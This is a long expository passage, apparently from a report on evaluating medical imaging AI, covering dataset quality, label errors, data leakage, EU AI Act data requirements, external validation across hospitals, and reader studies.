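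Muthu and Shalen scored four well-known public datasets on 22 related points, with results from 20% to 39%. The scores are partly unfair because one point is for a machine-readable marker that no dataset outside VIDS would have had a reason to include. The provenance result is more informative, with the four datasets averaging 8% on the five points about who made and reviewed the annotations.

Muthu and Shalen admit that poor data can pass. Their own example dataset of 100 chest CT patients passes all 21 rules, although 11 of the patients have no annotations and the annotators are identified only as a panel of radiologists because the original project hid their identities. The rule on splits requires only a file that lists them, so a dataset with the same patient in both the training and test sets could pass. An auditor would have to write a separate check for this overlap.

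### Wrong labels and disagreement between readers

During training, a wrong label pushes the network's weights in the wrong direction. *LiLAW* (2025), a paper on learning from unreliable labels, tests the effect by randomly changing 10% to 50% of the labels in ten public sets of medical images. The same error rate reduced accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. With half the labels changed, accuracy under ordinary training fell from 75.7% to 60.8% on retinal scans and from 79.9% to 68.0% on skin lesions, but only from 95.5% to 92.9% on tissue slides.

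Random errors are also easier to handle, because they partly cancel out over thousands of images. Real errors follow patterns. If radiologists tend to overlook nodules behind the heart, a network trained on their labels will learn to leave them unmarked. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) therefore includes three datasets with errors from clinical work alongside artificial ones.

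To estimate how reliable the labels are, two readers usually label the same images without seeing each other's answers. Here are invented results for 200 chest X-rays.

| | Reader B: nodule | Reader B: no nodule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: nodule | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Reader A: no nodule | 10 | 160 | 170 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

The readers agree on 180 of 200 images, or 90%. But most X-rays have no nodule, so two readers who marked 15% of images at random would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

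κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745, so κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The figure is low because both readers saw a nodule on only 20 of the 40 images where at least one did.

Kappa depends on how common the finding is. If each reader had marked half the images and they had still agreed on 90%, kappa would have been 0.80. An auditor should therefore ask for the whole table. A high kappa also does not prove that the labels are right, since both readers may miss the same nodules.

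For outlines drawn around a lesion, the equivalent measure is the Dice score, which is twice the overlapping area divided by the sum of the two areas. The radiologists in the VIDS example dataset averaged 0.78 when outlining the same lung nodules. Software that scored much higher than 0.78 against one radiologist's outlines would probably be copying that radiologist's habits.

### Labels taken from routine reports

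Paying radiologists to label hundreds of thousands of images is too expensive for most projects, so developers often extract labels from existing hospital reports. The best-known example is CheXpert, a dataset of 224,316 chest X-rays labeled by a language-processing program that recorded which diseases each report mentioned.

A radiologist writes a report to answer another doctor's question, and may leave out an old scar that is already known or mention a pneumonia that is evident only from the patient's fever. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that most labelling programs assign labels to a whole report or examination, even when the examination includes several images and the disease is visible in only one. The paper warns that networks can learn to reproduce errors in the labels, score well against those labels and then fail in the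 clinic.

Label errors can make a worse tool score higher than a perfect one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays show pneumonia, and the labels taken from reports miss 20 of these and wrongly add 18 others, leaving 98 X-rays labelled as pneumonia. A perfect tool flags all 100 real cases, but only 80 of them are among the 98 labelled images, so its measured sensitivity is 82%. A second tool that has learned to copy the reports flags exactly the 98 labelled images and scores 100%, although it misses a fifth of the real pneumonias.

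Labels can also measure the wrong thing, even when they are accurate. Alderman and colleagues describe an American program that was supposed to estimate patients' need for care but learned from their past costs. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on others who were equally ill, so the program underestimated how ill Black patients were.

An auditor can check labels taken from reports by having experts relabel a random sample using the images. If 10% of 400 sampled labels are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 7% and 13%. Relabelling the whole test set is better, and it is usually practical because test sets are much smaller than training sets.

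### The same patient in the training and test sets

Data leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches the network during training. It often happens because one patient contributed many images. A brain MRI scan, for example, consists of many slices, and a developer who shuffles the slices before dividing them will put neighbouring slices of the same brain in both the training and test sets. Because all of a patient's slices have the same diagnosis, the network can get the right answer in the test by recognising the brain, without having learned anything about the disease.

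Data leakage can greatly inflate measured accuracy. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, a review of 44 studies, cites an experiment in which Yagis and colleagues divided the same dataset by slice and then by patient. Accuracy was 94% when they divided it by slice and 66% when they divided it by patient. Only two of the 44 studies met all three of the review's conditions for credible results.

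Leakage usually does less damage than that. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, a study on brain tumours, compared the same models trained on the same images with and without leakage, and found that leakage added 3 to 8 percentage points to accuracy. The average difference was close to zero for the 750 images that had no copy, and no other image from the same patient, in the training data. This is good evidence that leakage caused the gain on the other images. The researchers first estimated the effect at under half a percentage point, partly because their search for duplicates missed many.

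How to look for leakage depends on its form. *Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance* distinguishes five.

| Form of leakage | How an auditor can find it |
|---|---|
| Exact copies of an image | Compare digital fingerprints of the files |
| Resized or recompressed copies | Compare images by visual similarity |
| Different images of one patient | Match patient identifiers |
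| Neighbouring slices of one scan | Match scan and slice numbers |
| Image processing tuned on all the data before the split | Read the developer's code |

Public datasets often lack patient identifiers, so outsiders can find only duplicate images. A maker normally has the identifiers or can get codes from the hospital, and an auditor should be suspicious if it cannot produce them. Sometimes developers ignore identifiers that are available. According to *MalariaNet*, a widely used malaria dataset has 27,558 images of blood cells from about 200 patients' slides. Every filename includes the slide's identifier, yet researchers usually divide the data by cell. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of dental software, found that only four of 16 publications confirmed that the data had been divided by patient.

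Having many images per patient also makes results look more precise than they are, even without leakage. With *m* images per patient and a correlation ρ between the tool's errors on them, *n* images provide about as much information as *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] independent ones. The malaria set has about 138 cells per slide, so if ρ were only 0.05, its 27,558 cells would be equivalent to about 3,500 independent ones.

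### Missing groups and missing hard cases

A network that has seen few examples from a group may perform badly on it, and nobody will notice if the test set has equally few. Alderman and colleagues cite chest X-ray networks that missed more disease in underserved groups and a kidney-injury model that worked less well for women, but do not give the size of either gap.

A dataset can include many patients from a group and still represent that group poorly. If it includes plenty of people aged 20 to 40 but all of them are healthy, the network can learn that young people never have the disease. METRIC calls this a failure of coverage. Some groups are recorded only under a category such as "other". Measurements may also be less accurate for some patients. For example, finger-clip pulse oximeters overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin.

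An auditor should count the diseased cases in each important group of the test set. Suppose the head CT tool's test set had included ten children with bleeds and the tool had found all ten. The measured sensitivity would be 100%, but the 95% lower limit would be only about 74%, because a tool with a true sensitivity of 74% would still have about a 5% chance of finding all ten. The maker could truthfully say it had tested the tool on children but would still know very little about how well it detects their bleeds.

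Hard cases are also left out deliberately. In the dental review, nearly all the studies excluded poor-quality images, so their test sets were easier than daily practice. The review does not measure how much this raised accuracy, but a hypothetical example shows the possible effect. If a tool finds 92% of disease on clear images and 60% on poor ones, and poor images make up 15% of the diseased cases, its overall sensitivity is 0.85 × 92% + 0.15 × 60% = 87%, but a maker that left out the poor images would report 92%.

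No statistic from the remaining images can reveal this. The auditor has to go back to the hospital's records for the same period, count the eligible examinations, and get a reason for each one missing from the dataset. If the excluded images still exist, the maker can run the tool on them. Some exclusions are legitimate, since the tool may also reject unreadable images in use. The maker should then report how many images the tool rejects, because those patients get no result from it.

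### What the AI Act's words could mean in practice

The AI Act's data requirements, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, contain no numerical values. The table lists ways an auditor could test each requirement.

| Wording of the Act | What an auditor can measure | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| "relevant" | Share of images with the right body part, age range and type of machine | Whether the labels stand for what the tool claims to detect |
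| "sufficiently representative" | Differences from the intended patients; diseased cases in each group | Which groups matter, and how large a difference is acceptable |
| "free of errors", as far as possible | Error rate in a relabelled sample; kappa; duplicates | Whose opinion counts as correct, and how much more checking is reasonable |
| "complete" | Missing entries; excluded examinations | Whether what is missing would change the result |
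| Suited to the setting of use | Differences between hospitals in patients and equipment | When a new setting requires new data |

Machine-learning researchers usually call a dataset "complete" when no entries are blank, while an older tradition in data-quality research also uses the word for breadth and scope. For a tool used on children, a dataset of adults with every field filled in is complete in the first sense but seriously incomplete in the second. The Act ties completeness to the intended purpose, which supports the broader reading.

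The Act also lets makers meet these requirements with a combination of datasets. This is practical, but it can lead to shortcut learning. If a maker fills a gap in ages by adding data from healthy children at one hospital to data from sick adults at another, the network can learn to predict disease from age or hospital. An auditor should check the balance of disease within each source as well as in the combined data.

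Checking for bias often requires information that datasets lack, such as ethnicity. *Article 4a* of the amended Act allows makers to process such sensitive data in exceptional cases, as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This does not help if the hospital never recorded the data.

European standards bodies are writing a more detailed standard, prEN 18284. It will define metrics and methods for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* project page. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) outlines a draft with a section on the independence of test data, which Article 10 does not spell out. Davenport, who leads the working group, was still asking for help with measures of bias for a companion standard. Both standards were unfinished in July 2026, according to *AI ACT and Standardization*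 (2026), a Luxembourg government factsheet. Until they are published, two notified bodies could assess the same dataset and reach different but defensible conclusions.

### Whether better scores predict better performance

Checking test data needs little evidence to justify it, because a test that includes training patients or scores the tool against wrong answers does not measure its accuracy on new patients. The experiments on leakage show that the resulting error can be large. Fixing these faults makes the accuracy figure more believable but does not improve the tool.

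The evidence is weaker for training data. In the papers that Schwabe and colleagues reviewed, more data improved performance, but the gains shrank as datasets grew. Most experimenters deliberately degraded one aspect of a dataset, for instance by swapping labels or blurring images, and measured the fall in accuracy. Few tested how well the network then performed on new kinds of data, which is what matters to a hospital. Schwabe and colleagues recommend prioritizing six of their original dimensions, among them variety and human error, but this ranking is their own estimate.

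Becker and colleagues think fixed thresholds that suit every use are unlikely to exist, and the results in *LiLAW* support this. A rule that no more than 10% of labels may be wrong would have been needlessly strict for the tissue slides, where accuracy fell by a tenth of a point at that level, and arguably too lax for the skin lesions, where it fell by nearly four points. Better data can even lower the reported score, because a test set with more varied patients and rarer diseases is harder.

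None of METRIC, STANDING Together and VIDS includes a study showing that tools built on high-scoring data make fewer mistakes in hospitals. Such a study would require scoring the training data of many products and comparing the scores with each product's accuracy at hospitals that supplied none of that data. Makers rarely let outsiders see their training data, so a regulator or a group of notified bodies would probably have to run the study.

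## Tests on recorded cases from other hospitals

External validation means testing a finished tool on patients from hospitals that supplied none of its development data. The test is usually retrospective, so it can cover hundreds of thousands of stored cases. It is also the simplest way to find out whether a tool's good results depended on something peculiar to the hospitals that did supply the data.

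### How a team runs the test

Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) report one of the largest tests of this kind in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*. They ran eight commercial products for diabetic eye disease on stored photographs from the NHS screening programme in north-east London. None of the products' makers had used these photographs for development.

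A team first locks the software, recording the version and the operating threshold before anyone sees a result. The version matters because makers keep retraining their networks. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one mammography product. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. A team that chooses the threshold afterwards can pick whichever setting looks best on those cases. Six of the eight retinal products had a second threshold, and Rudnicka and colleagues reported the results at that threshold separately.

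Next the team selects the cases. The safest method is to take every eligible examination from a fixed period, because this keeps blurred images and borderline disease in the test. The London team took all screening visits from January 2021 to December 2022, and 201,438 of them had complete grades. If a disease is rare, a team can take every diseased case but only a random sample of the healthy ones. This does not distort sensitivity or specificity, but the team then has to calculate the PPV using the true prevalence.

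The team also chooses the reference standard in advance and hides the tool's output from the people who set it. In London the standard was the final grade from up to three trained graders. The choice of standard can change the result considerably. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* reports an AUC of 0.98 when the researchers counted only cancers found at screening, and 0.93 when they added cancers diagnosed between screenings. The higher figure leaves out cancers that the radiologists missed, many of which the software missed too.

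*Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) used CT scans to confirm what was on each chest X-ray, a reference standard that could be too strict. Of the 783 nodules found on CT, 588 were not visible on the X-ray, and the researchers excluded them. If those nodules had been counted, software that flagged every visible nodule would have had a sensitivity of only 25%. Excluding them is fair to the software, but a patient may want to know how often an X-ray read with software misses a nodule, visible or not.

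The software then processes the images in the form hospitals would send them, and the team counts every failure. Rudnicka and colleagues treated a crash or an unreadable photograph as a positive result, because a human grader would have to look at that patient. The software's makers never saw the human grades.

Finally, the team reports sensitivity and specificity, with confidence intervals, for each hospital and each important group of patients, because an overall figure can hide large differences. In a mammography competition run by the Radiological Society of North America, the algorithms found 68.1% of cancers in the Australian data but 52% in the American data, according to AuntMinnie's *Algorithms from RSNA's AI mammography challenge perform well*.

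### How many cases a test needs

The formula for a confidence interval, turned round, gives the number of diseased cases *n* needed to estimate a sensitivity *p* to within a margin *d*:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of five percentage points, *n* = 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, which rounds up to 139. If 1% of people have the disease, the team needs about 13,900 people to find 139 cases. Halving the margin quadruples both numbers. The sample rarely has too few healthy people. In this example, it would include enough to estimate a specificity of 90% to within half a percentage point.

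Each subgroup needs 139 cases. If the smallest subgroup makes up 5% of patients and has the same prevalence as the others, the team needs records from about 278,000 people. The London team planned for 200,000 screening visits because they wanted similarly precise results for White, Black and South Asian patients on proliferative retinopathy, the most dangerous form. It appeared in 1,978 visits, or just under 1%.

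A sample of 139 cases is enough to estimate a sensitivity of 90%, but often too small to show that it exceeds 85%. If the true sensitivity is 90%, the measured figure will fall below that about half the time by chance, and the lower end of the confidence interval will then drop below 85%. For a 90% chance of passing such a test, a maker needs roughly three times as many cases.

### Why accuracy changes between hospitals

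Dataset shift takes several forms, and a new hospital may bring all of them at once.

| Type of shift | What differs at the new hospital | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | How the same disease looks on the image | Thicker CT slices |
| Patient mix | Age, severity, other illnesses, earlier treatment | Many women who have had breast surgery |
| Prevalence | How common the disease is | A screening centre instead of a specialist clinic |
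| Labelling | What the reference standard counts as disease | A panel of radiologists instead of routine reports |

Soliman (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, simulated changes in how CT scans are acquired, using 21 public chest scans. Averaging neighbouring slices into 5 mm slices reduced a network's sensitivity for lung nodules from 45.2% to 26.2%, because a small nodule blends into the tissue above and below it. Adding noise to simulate a lower radiation dose reduced it by only about four percentage points. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the study used only 21 scans and one freely available network.

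*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* describes a test of one commercial product on 22,673 mammograms from three types of machine. The product did notably worse than the usual reading by two radiologists when a single threshold was used for all three types, according to the University of St. Gallen's *New Publication in Insights into Imaging* (2026). Using a separate threshold for each type cut the number of flagged mammograms by almost a third, but the product still performed poorly on one type.

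*Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems* used 112,621 mammograms from Philips and GE machines to test four programs that predict future breast cancer. Only one program's AUC differed significantly between the machines. But AUC measures how well a program ranks patients by risk, so a program could have the same AUC on both machines and still need a different threshold on each.

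Patient mix can affect a tool's accuracy even when the equipment is the same. Sarah Eskreis-Winkler, a radiologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, presented findings that authorised tools may be less accurate than published at centres with many women who have had breast-conserving treatment (AuntMinnie's *AI's performance in clinical settings may differ from literature* (2025)). Surgery and radiotherapy leave scars that can look like a tumour.

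A change in prevalence upsets the probabilities a tool gives, even if diseased and healthy images look exactly as they did before. The correct probability follows from the odds:

new odds = stated odds × [new prevalence / (1 − new prevalence)] / [old prevalence / (1 − old prevalence)]

Suppose a tool is perfectly calibrated in a clinic where 20% of patients have cancer, and is then used at a screening centre where 1% do. When the tool gives a 50% probability of cancer at the screening centre, the actual probability is about 4%.

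Differences in labelling can make a network appear to improve. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. One network, unchanged, had an average AUC over ten findings of 0.829 at the NIH and 0.893 in Hanoi. The NIH labels came from routine reports, whereas five radiologists had agreed on each Hanoi label, so fewer correct outputs counted as errors in Hanoi. The Hanoi images were also more uniform, with none of the front-to-back views that hospitals often take of patients in bed.

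### Networks that recognise the hospital

In a well-known early study of shortcut learning, published in 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from the NIH. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. A program that simply labelled every Mount Sinai image as pneumonia would have had an AUC of about 0.86 on the combined images, and a network could identify the hospital almost perfectly. The AUC of a pneumonia network trained on both sources fell from 0.93 to 0.82 when the researchers tested it on images from Indiana.

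AuntMinnie's *Accuracy of AI algorithms may drop with independent data* reports another comparison from the period, which shows how hard it is to interpret a drop in accuracy on independent data. Researchers trained two networks to separate normal from abnormal X-rays, one on NIH images and the other on images from Rhode Island Hospital.

| | AUC on NIH images | AUC on Rhode Island images |
|---|---|---|
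| Trained at the NIH | 0.900 | 0.924 |
| Trained at Rhode Island | 0.855 | 0.960 |

The NIH network scored higher on the Rhode Island images than on the NIH images, but the locally trained network scored higher still on the Rhode Island images. Those images were therefore probably easier or better labelled, and the NIH network had lost accuracy despite its higher score. Comparison with a network developed at the new hospital lets testers separate the difficulty of the cases from the accuracy lost in the move, but they rarely have such a network.

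More recently, *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* tested seven network designs on four public datasets. A separate network identified which dataset an image came from with near-perfect accuracy. This shows that the images contain clues to their source, but not that a network trained to find disease relies on them.

In the same study, a network trained on NIH images had an AUC of 0.921 on other NIH images but only 0.516 on images from Stanford, little better than chance. When Chapagai and colleagues moved a similar network from the NIH to Stanford, its average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. The hospitals alone can't explain such a large difference between the two results. The teams trained their networks differently, tested different findings and used different labels at Stanford. Any of these could be responsible, so a reported failure at a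 new hospital needs as much checking as a reported success.

An external test reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working at the new hospital. The network that graded the severity of COVID-19 by breathing tubes might do well at ten outside hospitals, because doctors everywhere give tubes to the sickest patients. A tester would have to compare the network's grades for severely ill patients with and without tubes to detect the shortcut.

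Some developers offer heatmaps instead, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the score, but a plausible heatmap is weak evidence that a diagnosis is right. Chapagai and colleagues checked heatmaps on 520 findings at Stanford. The better network's heatmap had its hottest point inside the finding in 57.5% of cases, whereas radiologists asked to mark the same findings hit them in 88.8%. The researchers also measured how much each heatmap concentrated on the chest. Combining this measure with the network's confidence barely improved predictions of which outputs were wrong, and at the Hanoi hospitals it made those predictions worse for one network.

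### The same AUC with a different sensitivity

A tool can rank patients just as well at a new hospital and still miss many more of the diseased ones. For example, a tool's scores might follow a bell curve in each group, with a standard deviation of 10, centred on 30 for healthy patients and 56 for diseased ones, and the maker might set the threshold at 43. If different image processing at a new hospital shifts every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same but the number of diseased patients who score below the threshold changes.

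| | Original hospital | All scores 10 points lower | All scores 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, healthy / diseased | 30 / 56 | 20 / 46 | 40 / 66 |
| AUC | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity at 43 | 90% | 62% | 99% |
| Specificity at 43 | 90% | 99% | 62% |

If scores fall by 10 points, the hospital misses nearly four times as many cases, but the AUC stays the same because the ranking does not change.

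In an extreme example reported by Chapagai and colleagues, one network flagged 42.4% of the X-rays with fluid in the lungs at the NIH. At Stanford, with the same threshold, it flagged only one of 121 (0.8%), although its AUC for this finding was still above 0.82. Scores can also rise at a new hospital. In most of the transfers between public datasets described above, sensitivity was very high and specificity very low, so a hospital using those networks would have had a very large number of false alarms.

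In the imaginary example, moving the threshold to 33 would restore the original performance. A hospital can do this only if the maker lets it change the threshold, and it needs some labelled local cases to find the right value. It should then test the new threshold on other cases, because it chose the threshold to fit the first set.

### How much accuracy tools lose

The most widely cited summary is *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022), which reviewed 86 algorithms with both internal and external results. Performance was measured on a scale from 0 to 1. On external data, 70 algorithms (81%) did at least slightly worse, including 42 (49% of all 86) that lost at least 0.05, of which 21 (24% of all 86) lost at least 0.10. The other 44 algorithms, about half, lost less than 0.05 or nothing.

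Some of these losses are probably due to chance. External datasets tended to be smaller, and a tool that works equally well everywhere would still score lower at the second hospital about half the time, but chance cannot easily explain a share as high as 81%. Yu and colleagues also warn that where an algorithm did better externally, the cause may be data leakage or unrepresentative cases. They found no study feature associated with the size of the loss, so a buyer cannot use their review to predict which tools will perform well at other hospitals.

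Another review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, found a similar drop. Across 77 comparisons, performance fell by an average of 6% at external validation, and the results ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss.

Many researchers do not test their models on cases from other hospitals. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted a foundation model to medical images. The reviewers could confirm independent external validation in 173 (24.5%) and found evidence on calibration or uncertainty in only 10 (1.4%). Most of this work is research that may never lead to a product, and some teams may have done tests that they did not report. Still, the older review found external validation in 31% of its studies, so the practice does not appear to have become more common with newer models. The calibration figure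 is more worrying, because an AUC alone would not reveal the kind of failure that Chapagai and colleagues found.

### Commercial products on the same cases

A hospital can compare products by running them all on the same cases. The makers' brochures are of little use for this because each maker tests on different patients. The table gives the London results for referable disease, meaning disease serious enough to send the patient to a specialist.

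| Product | Sensitivity | False positives among people without referable disease |
|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 69.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 39.8% |
| EyeCheckup AI | 95.8% | 60.1% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 25.5% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 44.0% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 19.1% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 13.5% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 24.6% |

Part of the spread comes from the makers' choice of threshold. NEC's product detects nearly all disease but would leave human graders with 74% of the screening visits to check, compared with 23% for MONA's. Some products are also better at telling diseased eyes from healthy ones. Thresholds alone cannot explain why EyeArt beats EyeCheckup AI, OphtAI beats DRISTi and MONA beats Retmarker on both measures.

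The sensitivities look less alarming when broken down by severity. All eight products flagged at least 95.8% of proliferative disease, and most of the referable cases they missed were mild retinopathy with signs of damage at the centre of the retina. The NHS expects its human graders to exceed 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and only Remidio's product meets both figures. But the specificity standard is meant to prevent needless referrals to eye clinics, and Rudnicka and colleagues envisage human graders checking every positive result before any referral.

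Error rates differed between patient groups in ways a buyer could not have seen from an overall accuracy figure. DRISTi gave more false positives for White patients than for Black patients (54.4% against 37.8%), while EyeArt gave fewer (35.8% against 48.1%). Sensitivity for severe disease typically varied by less than two percentage points between groups.

Participation was voluntary, and 17 of the 25 invited companies did not take part, including the maker of IDx-DR. Companies that expect to do badly have the most reason to stay away, so the eight results may overstate the accuracy of the tools on the market, though some companies may have had commercial reasons unrelated to accuracy.

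Products for chest X-rays vary at least as much. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues compared two at their default thresholds on 1,707 X-rays from a Turkish hospital. One flagged 78.1% of patients with visible fractures and 76.9% of those with visible nodules, while the other flagged 23.3% and 46.3%. The less sensitive product gave fewer false alarms for nodules, so it may suit some departments better. But its sensitivity to fluid around the lungs fell from 72.3% to 44.7% when the X-ray came from a portable machine, while the other product's barely changed. The overall result could easily mislead an intensive care unit, which relies on portable machines. The researchers could not name the products, so their work is of little use to a buyer.

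*Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software* (Hall, 2026) describes a study of 5,235 people in which the sensitivities of seven products for lung cancer on chest X-rays ranged from 20.8% to 77.8%. *Commercial AI Varies in Lung Cancer Detection*, apparently about the same study, adds that the patients came from primary care. Some products found more cancers than the radiologists' reports and others found fewer, but all added false positives.

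Some external tests have had good results. In the Norwegian study of over a million mammograms from ten breast centres, researchers treated the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores as negative. Those examinations included only 1.8% of the cancers found at screening.

### How many hospitals are enough

The formula for the number of cases does not give the number of hospitals needed. Testing the tool on ten thousand cancers from one hospital would measure its sensitivity there very precisely, but would not show how much its sensitivity varies between hospitals.

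For that, statisticians use a prediction interval, the range in which the result at the next hospital will probably fall. With *k* hospitals, it is roughly

average ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*k*)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the hospitals' results and *t* is a multiplier that is large when *k* is small. Suppose large tests at three hospitals give sensitivities of 93%, 90% and 81%. The average is 88% and *s* is 6.2 points, but *t* is 4.3, so the interval is 88% plus or minus 31 points. The fourth hospital could see anything from 57% upwards. If ten hospitals showed the same spread, the margin would be about 15 points, and with thirty it would be about 13.

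On these assumptions, going from three hospitals to ten is well worth the trouble, but going from ten to thirty is not, because most of the remaining margin comes from real variation between hospitals. Among the FDA summaries that gave the number of sites, the median was four, which would give a margin of 22 points in this example. The calculation also assumes that the hospitals resemble a random sample of future users. Ten hospitals in one group, with the same scanners and similar patients, may provide little more information than one.

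Real prediction intervals can be even wider. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* combined nine external tests of models for diagnosing lupus, an autoimmune disease. The pooled sensitivity was 90%, with a 95% prediction interval of 32% to 99%. The interval for one radiology product should be narrower, because the nine tests involved different models and lupus models are not mainly imaging tools. Even so, an interval this wide is a good reason not to trust a pooled average on its own.

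### Local tests and general claims

In 2023 Alexey Youssef and colleagues argued that repeated validation at each hospital should replace external validation. In their view, a tool's accuracy varies from place to place, so results from other hospitals, however many, cannot show that it will work at the next one. They argued that a hospital only needs to know whether the tool currently works on its own patients and with its own scanners.

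Software that does well on recorded cases from other hospitals can still need local work before use. The best evidence for this comes from *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, which tested Google's mammography software. On 115,973 stored mammograms from five NHS screening services, the software found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. (Both figures are low because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and counted cancers that appeared later.) When the researchers then ran the software in shadow mode at 12 sites in the same country, they had to reset the threshold because the incoming data differed too much from the earlier data.

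Most hospitals cannot do all the testing themselves. A screening centre that sees 5,000 women a year, with six cancers per 1,000, finds about 30 cancers annually. It would need more than four and a half years to collect 139 cancers, and by then the maker would probably have replaced the software. Results for small groups of patients would take decades. A hospital that skipped external evidence would also learn of a serious fault only after paying for the tool, and perhaps after using it on patients.

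Tests across many hospitals and tests at a single hospital make up for each other's weaknesses. Tests across many hospitals can collect enough diseased cases to measure how well a tool separates them from healthy ones, and how much this varies. A single hospital has plenty of healthy cases, and 1,000 of them are enough to set a threshold that gives a specificity of 90%, to within about two percentage points. Sensitivity at the new threshold is less certain, because the hospital has to infer it from the multi-hospital tests and assume that the tool still separates diseased from healthy patients as well as it did elsewhere.

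## Reader studies and prospective trials

Most diagnostic tools help patients only by changing what a clinician does. A tool's accuracy alone does not determine how large that change is, because the clinician may ignore a correct mark or accept a wrong one. Suppose 100 X-rays each contain a nodule. A radiologist working alone finds 80 of the nodules, and the software marks 85, including 15 that the radiologist would miss. If the radiologist searches as carefully as before and accepts every correct mark, the two together find 95. If the radiologist dismisses ten of the 15 new marks and stops finding the ten nodules that the software missed but the radiologist would have found alone, the total falls to 75, fewer than either finds alone.

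*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes a trial in which accurate advice made almost no difference. Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose, and gave half of the doctors access to the language model GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and the others 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial used only six cases, and GPT-4 is long out of date, but a newer model would not help doctors who cannot tell when to believe it.

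### The multi-reader multi-case study

A multi-reader multi-case study is the usual way to measure how well clinician and tool perform together. Several clinicians, called readers, interpret the same set of stored cases with and without the tool. The FDA's 2022 guidance on detection software describes the design in detail. In the "fully crossed" version, every reader reads every case under both conditions, which gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases.

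If the software is meant for use throughout the reading, readers need separate sessions to interpret the cases with and without it. The FDA recommends a washout period of at least four weeks between sessions so that readers do not remember the cases. If the software is meant as a second look, readers can interpret each image alone and then see the marks straight away. In both designs, the investigators randomise the order of cases. For each case, readers can first make the decision a clinic would need, such as whether to recall the patient, and then score their suspicion on a finer scale. The investigators calculate sensitivity and specificity from the decisions and an AUC from the scores.

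The analysis has to allow for two sources of chance, since other radiologists would have responded differently to the tool and other cases would have been easier or harder. Roughly,

variance of the average gain = *V*(readers) / *R* + *V*(cases) / *C* + *V*(rest) / (*R* × *C*)

where *R* is the number of readers, *C* is the number of cases, and each *V* measures how much the gain varies from that source. Adding readers does nothing to the middle term, so a study with too few cases stays imprecise however many radiologists take part.

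Suppose five readers change their sensitivity by +6, +1, +4, −1 and +5 percentage points when they use a tool. The average gain is 3 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 6.6, so the tool may not help radiologists in general. With 20 readers and the same spread, the interval would be 1.6 to 4.4. Both intervals are too narrow because they ignore variation among cases. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* lists several statistical methods that account for variation among both readers and cases, some of which have free software.

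Many reader studies have few readers. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a 2014 review, found a median of six readers per study, and 69% of studies had fewer than ten. A more recent study of software for detecting tears in the aorta, *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI*, used three. Three radiologists can show that a tool is usable, but they are a poor sample of its potential buyers.

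### Where reader studies mislead

The FDA may accept a reader study on stored cases in place of a test in live care. A manufacturer can use such a study to meet the special control requiring that readers perform better with the software. The FDA also lets manufacturers enrich the case set with diseased or difficult cases. Without enrichment, a 200-case breast screening study would contain about one cancer.

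Readers who notice that cancers are common in an enriched set may mark more images as suspicious, which the FDA calls context bias. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five experienced readers recalled between 18.5% and 34% of cases when they could recall as many as they wanted, although the Australian norm for a first screening is 10%. The researchers suggest that the readers expected an enriched set, knew that no patient would actually be recalled, and lacked the earlier images and clinical history they normally rely on.

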